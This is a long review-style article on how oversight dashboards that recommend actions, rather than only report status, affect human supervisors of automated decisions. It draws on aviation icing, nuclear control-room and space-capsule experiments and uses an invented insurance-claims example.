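# How displays that suggest actions affect human supervision of automated decisions

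## Supervising automated decisions through a display

In supervisory control, a machine makes decisions and carries them out while a person, the overseer, monitors it and can intervene. Overseers usually monitor the machine through a screen, called the oversight dashboard, which shows the system's decisions, its warnings and the available interventions. Designers can make the dashboard show only the facts of a case, or they can add a recommended action, a place in a ranked queue, a red label or an approve button. Any of these additions can change what overseers check, how much evidence they want before acting and when they step in.

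This arrangement is older than present-day AI. In the 1970s, engineers looked for ways to do underwater work at depths that endangered divers. One was a remotely operated arm that the operator controlled through a computer. With a system under development at MIT, an operator could record the commands for unscrewing a nut and dropping it into a box, then run the sequence with one button. The operator watched the arm move and could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed such work and examined how the operator's job changes with the amount of automation.

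*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight is effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, so diligent monitoring is not enough. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence justifies intervening. The dashboard's design affects whether a cue appears on the screen, whether the overseer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly.

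### Approval, veto and later correction

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-step scale of levels of automation. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then suggests one, and at the top it decides and acts alone. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this single step changes the person's role in kind, because the process no longer waits for approval but runs by default unless a person intervenes.

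Decisions that require approval pile up when the overseer is away, whereas decisions subject only to a veto all take effect, including the wrong ones. Approvers therefore tend to face a queue that somebody wants cleared, while overseers with a veto need some reason to look at a case.

One person can hold both powers over the same machine. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, which is a gate, and reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which is a switch. It also brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could object, so the driver can only adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand.

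Overseers can also correct decisions afterwards. For Baum and Laux, the distinction depends on whether an overseer can intervene before a decision takes effect, however long the intervention takes. An insurer that holds its refusal letters until Friday gives its overseer a veto all week. Once the letters are out, the overseer can still reverse a refusal or have the system changed, but the customer has already read the letter. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement that allowed only later correction. Over three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference. They had some reason to doubt it, since the comments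 fed into only one update of the assistant.

Whether approval counts as oversight is disputed. Baum and Laux reserve the word for the corrective role, and say that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging it is not an overseer. Faas and colleagues write that such a routine gate "supplies no oversight at all". Routine clicking is surely not oversight, but a person who reads each request and refuses the bad ones does stop bad actions, and often nobody else is in a position to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this situation with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. The agent asks the user for permission as it works, so a user who only wanted a job done ends up supervising their own tool. It is more useful to call anyone an overseer if they watch the system and can really correct or stop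 it, whether by refusing a request or by reversing a decision.

The number of decisions often determines what kind of control a human supervisor has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. When an agent works on a long task, a person cannot approve every action. Reviewing overall results is feasible at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Handling exceptions seems to be the workable compromise, but it requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and someone has to build that signal and decide how to display it.

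### Four stages that a machine can take over

The ten-step scale describes how much authority the computer has, but not over which part of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can do a little or a lot of the work at each stage.

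When a hospital patient has a worsening infection, a monitor that collects temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results and marks the abnormal values automates the gathering of information. Software that combines those values into a diagnosis of "probable sepsis", a dangerous reaction to infection, automates the analysis. If the software also names an antibiotic and a dose, it has selected an action. An infusion pump that then starts the drug by itself carries out that action. A doctor who sees only the marked values still has to work out what is wrong, whereas a doctor who is shown an antibiotic can simply agree, though agreeing without looking at the patient may be a bad idea.

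The stages can be automated to different degrees. A hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or a doctor can make the diagnosis unaided and let software choose the drug.

The degree of automation is how much of this work, from gathering information to carrying out the action, the machine does. It rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one. The measure can be used only for ranking. The self-starting pump has a higher degree of automation than the monitor, but nobody can say how many times higher. Some pairs can't even be ranked. For example, one program might make a full diagnosis and stop, while another makes a rough diagnosis and lists some possible drugs. The first does more of the analysis and the second more of the selection, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

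Displays can usefully be divided into those that present an analysis and those that select an action. A status display shows the state of a system or a case and leaves the choice of action to the person. The marked blood values and "probable sepsis" both belong on a status display. A recommendation display, called a command display in the aviation literature, shows which action to take. Aviation researchers have compared the two kinds in studies of pilots flying into icing conditions.

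These schemes are good for sorting displays but less dependable for predicting behaviour. Sheridan expressed some surprise in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher Kaber that models of stages and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what observers find there. A display's place in the four stages is therefore a reason to suspect some effect on the overseer, but an experiment is needed to show it.

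### A week of insurance claims

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI system to pay or refuse 10,000 claims a week, and the system gets 100 of them wrong. Checking every claim would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each. The insurer therefore runs a second program, a detector, which flags decisions that may be wrong for an overseer. It flags 585 decisions, 90 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
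|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 90% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the correct ones (495 of 9,900). But correct decisions are so common that only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, point to a mistake. An overseer who reversed every flagged decision would correct 90 errors and introduce 495 new ones. Including the 10 errors the detector missed, the week would end with 505 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if the overseer had done nothing. The overseer is therefore useful only if they can use the dashboard to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

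In one flagged claim, a homeowner asked for $4,200 for water damage. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks, and the AI system refused the claim as a slow leak. The plumber had written "joint failed suddenly" on the invoice, and the detector flagged the claim because that text conflicted with the reason for the refusal. The detector does not process photographs, and one photograph in the file shows floorboards with months of rot. The refusal was correct, as it is for 11 of every 13 flagged claims.

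The insurer could put this claim on the screen in four ways, all with the same documents attached.

| Version | What the screen shows | What remains for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The refusal and its stated reason, the claim form, the invoice, the photographs and the policy clause | Find the conflict, judge what happened to the pipe, choose an action, enter it |
| Diagnosis | The same, plus "Refusal may be wrong: invoice describes a sudden failure" | Judge whether the diagnosis holds, choose an action, enter it |
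| Recommended action | The same documents, plus "Reverse the refusal and pay $4,200" | Accept or reject the recommendation, enter the decision |
| Recommended action with a button | The same recommendation, plus a button marked "Reverse and pay" | Click, or decline to click |

The versions that show the raw data and the diagnosis are status displays, and the other two are recommendation displays. In the version with the button, the machine also carries out the action once the overseer approves, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

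If the overseer in this case can only pay or refuse, the diagnosis "refusal may be wrong" is close to a recommendation to pay. Diagnosis and recommendation differ more when the overseer can also send an assessor, telephone the plumber or pay part of the claim, because the diagnosis then leaves the overseer to choose what to do.

In every version, the file contains the photograph of the rotten floorboards, and opening it would largely settle the case. The versions differ in how much the overseer can do without opening it. An overseer shown raw data has to read something before they can do anything sensible, while one given the button can close the case in a second.

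### Wrong advice and needless intervention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when an overseer clicks "Reverse and pay" on the plumbing claim because the screen recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. An overseer who opens only flagged claims will miss all ten of the insurer's unflagged mistakes in this way.

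Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Fewer than one in 900 of the unflagged claims is wrong, so an overseer who samples a handful of them each week may be using their time well. But a handful may be far too few if some of the ten mistakes affect families who cannot afford to repair their only house. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of complacency until somebody has worked out what rate was reasonable.

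The research literature has no established term for a display that pushes towards an action more strongly than its reliability, or the overseer's means of checking it, warrants. This report uses "over-actionable" as a working label. The label covers two harms, following wrong advice and intervening where nothing is wrong. In the plumbing claim they coincide, because the advice was to reverse a correct decision, but each can also occur alone. If the screen recommends leaving a wrong refusal in place and the overseer complies, they have followed bad advice without intervening. A red banner beside a large stop button might lead an overseer to halt a system that is working properly, though nothing on the screen recommended it in words. Gaube and colleagues include the harm from incorrect interventions, along with the AI system's own errors, among the risks that good oversight has to reduce.

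Whether a button is over-actionable depends on how often the flags are right, how easily the overseer can see the evidence, and how easily a mistake can be undone. "Reverse and pay" is over-actionable when only 2 flags in 13 are right and the decisive photograph is in an unopened attachment. If 99 flags in 100 were right and the insurer could easily recover a mistaken payment, the same button would mostly save the overseer some typing.

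## Displays that report a state and displays that recommend an action

### Pilots in icing conditions

Experimenters have compared status displays with recommendation displays in several jobs, and the best-known comparison comes from aviation. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots have trouble sensing by how much. The sensors in use around 2000 mostly detected ice buildup, which is a poor guide to its effect on performance and control. The data recorder on an airliner that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 stored 96 measurements that later helped investigators find the cause, but none of that information reached the crew in time to help them. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) proposes a system that would estimate the ice's effect from the aircraft's motion and inform the crew.

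The designers still had to decide what to show the pilots. In 2001, Nadine Sarter, who worked on the system, and her colleague Schroeder published a test of two options. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was and how severe, and one had a command display that showed what to do with the aircraft's pitch, power and flaps. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Between approaches, the experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing was of a familiar kind, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

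Wrong information is dangerous in this task because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, the two stalls need conflicting remedies, and the wrong remedy makes the stall worse. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the wing stalls, but pull back and raise the flaps if the tailplane stalls.

Both aided groups handled the icing better than the unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information impaired performance particularly when pilots used the command display or when the icing was unfamiliar.

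A status display can still cause errors, because a pilot who believes a false report of ice on the tail will reason correctly to the wrong remedy. When wrong, the status display did less harm than the display that recommended an action, perhaps because pilots who had to work out the action themselves had another chance to notice that something didn't fit. That explanation is plausible, but a difference in how well the groups flew can't establish it.

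Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Perfection seems too strict a condition. Suppose that a recommendation display raises the share of cases handled well by *G* percentage points over a status display when the aid is right, and lowers it by *L* points when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the recommendation display does better overall when

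*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With invented values of 5 points for *G* and 20 points for *L*, the two displays perform equally well when the aid is right 80% of the time. If a recommendation gains nothing over a good diagnosis, *G* is zero and the status display is better whenever the aid is less than 100% reliable. This simple version counts every badly handled case as equally serious. In aviation, one stall near the ground may outweigh hundreds of slightly smoother approaches, and the break-even point is then much closer to 100%.

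### Other tests of wrong advice

Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990, in a laboratory air-defence task. Participants identified aircraft with help from an imperfect aid, which gave either information about an aircraft's status or a recommended identification. The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it reported status. The task involved no stalls or conflicting remedies, so the icing result is probably not specific to flying in ice.

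In 1994 Layton, Smith and McCoy studied a slower kind of decision, in which professional airline pilots used one of three versions of a planning tool to reroute a flight around bad weather. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences. Another version also let the pilot set constraints, such as a limit on turbulence, and ask for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route without being asked. In a scenario where the computer's proposal was poor, pilots who received it unasked were more inclined to accept it than pilots who had first explored routes themselves. They had the means to examine alternatives, so a bad recommendation can do harm even outside emergencies that leave no time to think.

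Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied how the harm from an aid's errors varies with its reliability. Eighteen participants paired enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command post. One form of the aid only organised the relevant information. The other three recommended decisions by ranking every possible pairing, listing the best few, or naming a single choice. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Reliable help of any kind sped up decisions compared with no aid. At 80% reliability, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information. At 60%, errors reduced accuracy with both types of aid.

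The gap between the two kinds of aid therefore appeared when the recommendations were usually right. Participants may have trusted the more reliable aid more and caught fewer of its mistakes. If so, a designer can't treat *L* in the formula above as a constant. Raising an aid's reliability from 60% to 80% makes wrong recommendations rarer, but it can also make people less likely to catch each one. The improvement may still be well worth making, but designers would need to measure the harm from a wrong recommendation again at the new reliability.

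These experiments all suggest that a wrong recommendation is worse than a wrong diagnosis. But they are small and differ in almost everything except that comparison, so they can't be used to estimate how much worse. In a related test, however, Manzey and colleagues found no difference between kinds of aid.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but leave people worse off when it fails. It should also reduce their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system is doing and what will probably happen next.

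Few of the experiments reported effect sizes that could be averaged, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting from 0 for manual work. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is +1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example tests three displays, which show raw data, a diagnosis and a recommended action. Overseers with the recommended action decide significantly more claims correctly than either other group, and the other two groups do not differ. Of the three possible pairs of displays, the more automated display does better in two and ties in the third.

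Without ties, tau would be the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The usual correction for ties divides instead by the square root of 3 × 2, because three pairs are untied in one ranking and only two in the other. This gives 2 / 2.45, or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the recommendation improved accuracy by 2 percentage points or by 40.

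Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the values, counting every experiment equally.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

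The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Only one of the 16 experiments found worse routine performance with more automation, and three found no relation. Results varied more for the other measures. Five experiments found that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose, and the average effect was only just statistically significant.

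After obtaining their main results, Onnasch and colleagues examined the six experiments in their analysis that had varied automation across the line between analysing information and selecting an action, which also separates status displays from recommendation displays. In those six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual work. They suggested that this line is a critical boundary because people who choose actions themselves keep up with the situation and can take over when the automation breaks down, whereas people who no longer choose lose track.

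An experiment on weapon release gives the idea some independent support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to fire. Pilots who made that decision themselves responded faster on a separate monitoring task. But this comparison lies further along the scale than the proposed boundary, and faster responses don't show that the pilots would have caught a wrongly identified target.

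The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence for the boundary than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, with tau values of −0.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Two experiments from one group justify testing the boundary but not basing a design rule on it, especially since tau does not measure the size of either effect.

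The measure of failure is a bigger problem for applying the meta-analysis to oversight. "Return to manual work" means that the aid has stopped and the person knows they have to carry on without it. How well they do depends on whether they still have the skill and knowledge for the job. An overseer who receives a wrong recommendation first has to notice that something is wrong, while the aid is still running and looks the same as it did when it was right. Someone who is very good at taking over when an aid stops could still be poor at questioning its recommendations while it is running.

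The icing, air-defence and command-post experiments, which all tested wrong advice, are among the 18. But they contributed only to the averages for routine performance and workload, so none of the averages include their findings about wrong advice. Some other experiments contributed errors of following wrong advice to the average for situation awareness, which mixes them with results from questionnaires and tests of what people knew.

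The meta-analysis supports the claim that automation helps while it works, at least in laboratories. It gives weaker support to the claim that people cope less well when a highly automated system stops. The individual experiments are much better evidence than the meta-analysis for the claim that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

### A test in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Onnasch and colleagues reported that the pattern did not depend on participants' experience, but they had little evidence for this because only four of the experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning reported the results of those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

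| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Return to manual work | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own speciality, commercial simulator | −0.816 | No value | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | No value | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial pilots, full simulator (the icing experiment) | +1 | No value | No value |

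Jamieson and Skraaning saw little evidence here that the degree of automation predicts anything about complex work, and said that removing these experiments would presumably make the model better at predicting how students perform laboratory tasks after a few hours' training. Their criticism is fair, but the table is equally weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. Its only value for performance after a failure is a zero from the air traffic controllers. It lists the icing experiment only as a success for automation, although that experiment found a marked difference between displays when the aid was wrong.

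Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room, using software that guided them through written procedures. The software had four settings, from fully manual to highly automated. The data came from an earlier experiment, apparently one that the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, ran in 2002 for other purposes.

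In each scenario the crew spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure software then could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew was supposed to notice and shut off the flow with a separate block valve. Later, a disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system into use again, so a crew that had not dealt with the valve would face the same problem in worse circumstances. Some crews found the solution quickly, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem.

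Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, a trend that accounted for about 30% of the variation in their measure. According to the lumberjack account, crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and handled the failure less well. The study found no detectable effect of the degree of automation on workload or on performance after the failure.

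Their earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), cover three more studies from the same programme. In one, at a French simulator in 2002, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The statistics imply only about six participants, however, most of whom were engineers rather than licensed operators. In another, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help. The researchers picked out 17 moments in the records when operators had probably lost touch with the plant and, after expert review, concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

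In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning examined six realistic scenarios that experts had classified by level of automation in 1998. They tried to confirm the classification from logs of the automatic devices, counting how many were active, how long each ran and how often operators stepped in. Almost any classification of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. If the level of automation in a real plant can't be determined more reliably than that, a law relating it to human performance will be hard to confirm or refute. The problem is smaller for a dashboard, where one can check whether the screen names an action.

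### The reply and what survives it

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). They welcomed the use of trained professionals and accepted that the meta-analysis had too few, but denied that the experiment had tested their prediction.

Their main objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation people rely on, but in this experiment a valve failed. The procedure software neither broke down nor gave wrong instructions. Software that helps people manage faults might well help them more when it does more, as long as it keeps working.

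Skraaning and Jamieson later replied that this idea of failure is too narrow. In several airliner accidents, the automation worked as designed but received bad data from a faulty sensor, and the crew still experienced the result as an automation failure. This is a good argument for studying such failures, which most laboratory experiments ignore. But the stuck valve case still didn't involve a wrong recommendation. The procedure software stopped, which if anything is a sign that something is wrong, whereas an insurer's dashboard that recommends "Reverse the refusal and pay $4,200" gives no such sign.

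Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, and measuring only one side of it can't show that the trade-off is absent. This objection is correct, but a study can still test the prediction that people cope worse with failures under more automation without measuring the routine benefit.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant measurements had been, then scored how closely the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues doubted this measure too, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings might also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the measure avoided interrupting the crews, and that no measure of situation awareness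 is well validated for this kind of work. They also found it odd that Wickens and colleagues objected to this measure after accepting a loose collection of indirect measures in their meta-analysis. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the measure more valid. A rating given afterwards is a weak test of what an operator knew while the valve was stuck, so the rise in situation awareness deserves little weight.

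By contrast, the crews themselves reported poorer cooperation with the automation and more trouble staying in touch with the work as automation increased. According to the figures in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, these effects accounted for about 41% and 20% of the variation, similar in size to the effect on situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues thought the 2020 article had played them down. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the ratings could reflect unfamiliarity with new software or dislike of automation. That is possible, but experienced operators may also notice a loss of control before it affects measurable results. The ratings are a reason for concern about the more automated versions, but they are not evidence that crews performed worse with them.

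The last objection is that the experiment, with only eight crews in each condition, might have missed a real effect on performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and reported a larger analysis that added data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect of automation on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), and they put the analysis's statistical power at 94%. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of some assumed size, so an effect of that size would probably have shown up. The analysis could still have missed a smaller effect, which can matter in a nuclear plant. A Bayesian analysis would be more informative because it can measure how much the data favour "no effect" over a specified alternative.

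On balance, Jamieson and Skraaning have good grounds for rejecting the lumberjack effect as a general law. If more automation always made people worse at handling trouble, these crews' performance should have shown some sign of it. Control room designers can't predict how well operators will perform from the degree of automation alone. Wickens and colleagues are right that the experiment doesn't show what happens when the aid itself fails, and they conclude that the matter is still open.

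The dispute matters less for oversight dashboards than its length suggests, because neither side's main evidence is about people who receive a wrong recommendation from an aid that appears to be working. The icing experiment tested trained pilots in that situation, and nothing in the nuclear study contradicts its findings.

### Whether laboratory results carry over to experts

It is still unclear whether findings from students and paid volunteers apply to professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) addressed this question in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* by sorting experiments on AI advice according to their participants and tasks. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

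Five of the studies that found it had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had given them problems in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise on work unlike their own, for instance medical students labelling articles by topic. Three studied experts on a task that matched their real work, and these found much weaker automation bias. All four studies without automation bias also had experts doing their own kind of task. (The breakdown of the positive studies adds up to ten rather than nine, so at least one count is off.)

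These 13 or 14 studies can't show what causes the pattern. The studies with paid volunteers differed from the others in several ways at once. Many of them asked for predictions, which are harder and leave people with less to check the advice against. Ziadeh and Knoche think that much of the automation bias comes from a lack of incentive to review the advice properly, since people who are paid by the task want to finish quickly. If they are right, expertise alone will not protect an overseer from this bias. A claims specialist with 20 years' experience whose manager counts closed cases per hour has a similar incentive to hurry.

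The pilots in the icing experiment were experts doing their own kind of task, but they still did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. They did particularly badly when the icing was unfamiliar. One explanation that would also fit the survey is that experts resist bad advice when they can judge a case independently, which they may be unable to do in an unusual case even after a long career. That would be a problem for oversight, because a detector that flags unusual decisions will send overseers many of the cases in which their experience helps least. Neither the survey nor the icing experiment was designed to test this explanation.

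Laboratory experiments can also underestimate or overestimate how well experts detect failures. Failures in the laboratory usually occur at random, so participants can learn only how often they happen. In real jobs, failures have causes, and experienced staff may learn that an aid is less reliable with handwritten invoices or in freezing rain and check it more carefully in those cases. An experiment with random failures would then underestimate how well professionals do. However, experimenters usually fit several failures into one session, and people often miss the first but get better at detecting later ones. An overseer whose system fails once in several months may be as likely to miss each failure as the first, and so do worse than the experiments suggest.

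To find out how far novices can stand in for operators in research, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators. The NRC says the fourth further validated the earlier findings. This is encouraging for research on routine tasks, where a novice can learn the necessary steps, but less so for research on wrong recommendations, because spotting one often takes background knowledge that a novice can't learn quickly.

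Newer work has refined the question more than it has answered it. By 2024 the Halden researchers had set up a smaller laboratory to study automation that continues toward its own goals when it fails to detect a fault in the plant, or that masks the fault from the operators. This is closer to what went wrong with the insurer's water-damage claim. A direct test would give trained people the kind of case they normally handle, with either a diagnosis or a recommended action, and make the aid wrong about as rarely as it is in practice. Until someone runs such a test, the best estimate is that a wrong recommendation harms experts more than a wrong diagnosis does. The size of the difference probably depends on how well they can judge the case without the aid.

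## How a recommendation changes what the overseer checks

In the insurer's water-damage claim, the screen displays the recommendation "Reverse the refusal and pay $4,200", but a photograph in the file shows months of rot. An overseer can make this commission error in three ways. They may click the button without opening the photograph, which is incomplete checking. They may see the rot and follow the recommendation anyway, which is discounting contrary evidence. Or they may open the photograph and notice the wet floor but not the rot.

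Each way of accepting wrong advice needs a different remedy. Moving the photograph to the top of the screen would help the overseer who never opened it, but not the one who saw the rot and paid anyway. Many experiments on wrong advice record only the final decision, which is the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to know which evidence each person opened and, ideally, what they noticed in it.

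### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated space capsule

In the first experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the participant had to find the cause and send the matching repair order. The readings that distinguished one fault from another stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log contained every reading participants opened. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

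Fourteen participants worked without help. The others used one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third could also carry out those actions once the participant confirmed. These aids resemble the insurer's last three screens. Everyone had passed a test on the possible faults. The experimenters told the aided groups that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

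The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, then got one wrong.

| Aid | Participants | Got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis | 14 | 6 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list of actions and execution after confirmation | 14 | 5 (35.7%) |

When the aid was right, the aided groups correctly identified nearly 100% of faults, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided participants followed it, while 13 of the 14 unaided participants found the fault.

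The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. With groups of 14, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the most automated aid misled the fewest people, the opposite of the expected pattern. The task may explain why this result differs from that of the icing experiment. Each fault had its own repair order, so a participant who accepted the diagnosis had almost nothing left to decide, whereas a pilot who knew only the ice's location still had to choose pitch, power and flaps.

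Participants whose aid carried out the repair sent the correct order after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds in the other aided groups. They also spent significantly less time checking than the group that received only a diagnosis. All three groups received the same diagnoses, so having the aid offer to do the repair apparently made people quicker to accept its diagnosis.

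### Evidence opened but not taken in

The log shows that these participants opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and this share did not fall over time. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but unnecessary, which was a sensible way to save effort.

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas those who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. The two groups had spent similar times per reading while the aid was right, so a manager could not have used those times to predict who would later miss the error.

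People who noticed the conflict probably looked longer because they stopped to think about the number that didn't fit. The extra time therefore doesn't show that looking longer makes people notice more.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment partly to find out what people had taken in. They gave 88 other engineering students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked the participant which readings he or she had opened and what those readings had shown.

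Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis, six of them after incomplete checks. The other five had opened everything necessary, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one person knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed the same recall test.

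The recall test can't fully separate the routes. A participant might have seen the low flow, dismissed it and then misremembered it as normal. People who noticed a conflict also had more reason to remember the readings. The conclusion that discounting is rare depends on very few people, and on a task in which the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Discounting may be more common where the evidence is ambiguous, as a photograph of stained floorboards often is.

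The finding about logs is better supported. Across the two experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence they needed to reject it. An auditor who treated a complete log as proof of review would have accepted more than half of these wrong decisions as properly reviewed. An incomplete log is more informative because it shows which photographs the overseer can't have considered.

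Using a checking tool is similarly weak evidence of review. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. But some participants accepted answers without checking them, and some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which a log of checks would also have counted.

### Earlier failures, steady reliability and workload

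The second space-capsule experiment also tested whether people check better once they have seen the aid fail. Half the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. Of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail before, nine (about 20%) followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no detectable difference.

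Manzey and colleagues compared trust and checking in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Participants who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust in the aid fell sharply among those who saw the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking at nearly the same rate. Asking overseers how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they check. The gap of about five percentage points looks too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors, so the early failure may have made people pay more attention to the readings as well as open more of them.

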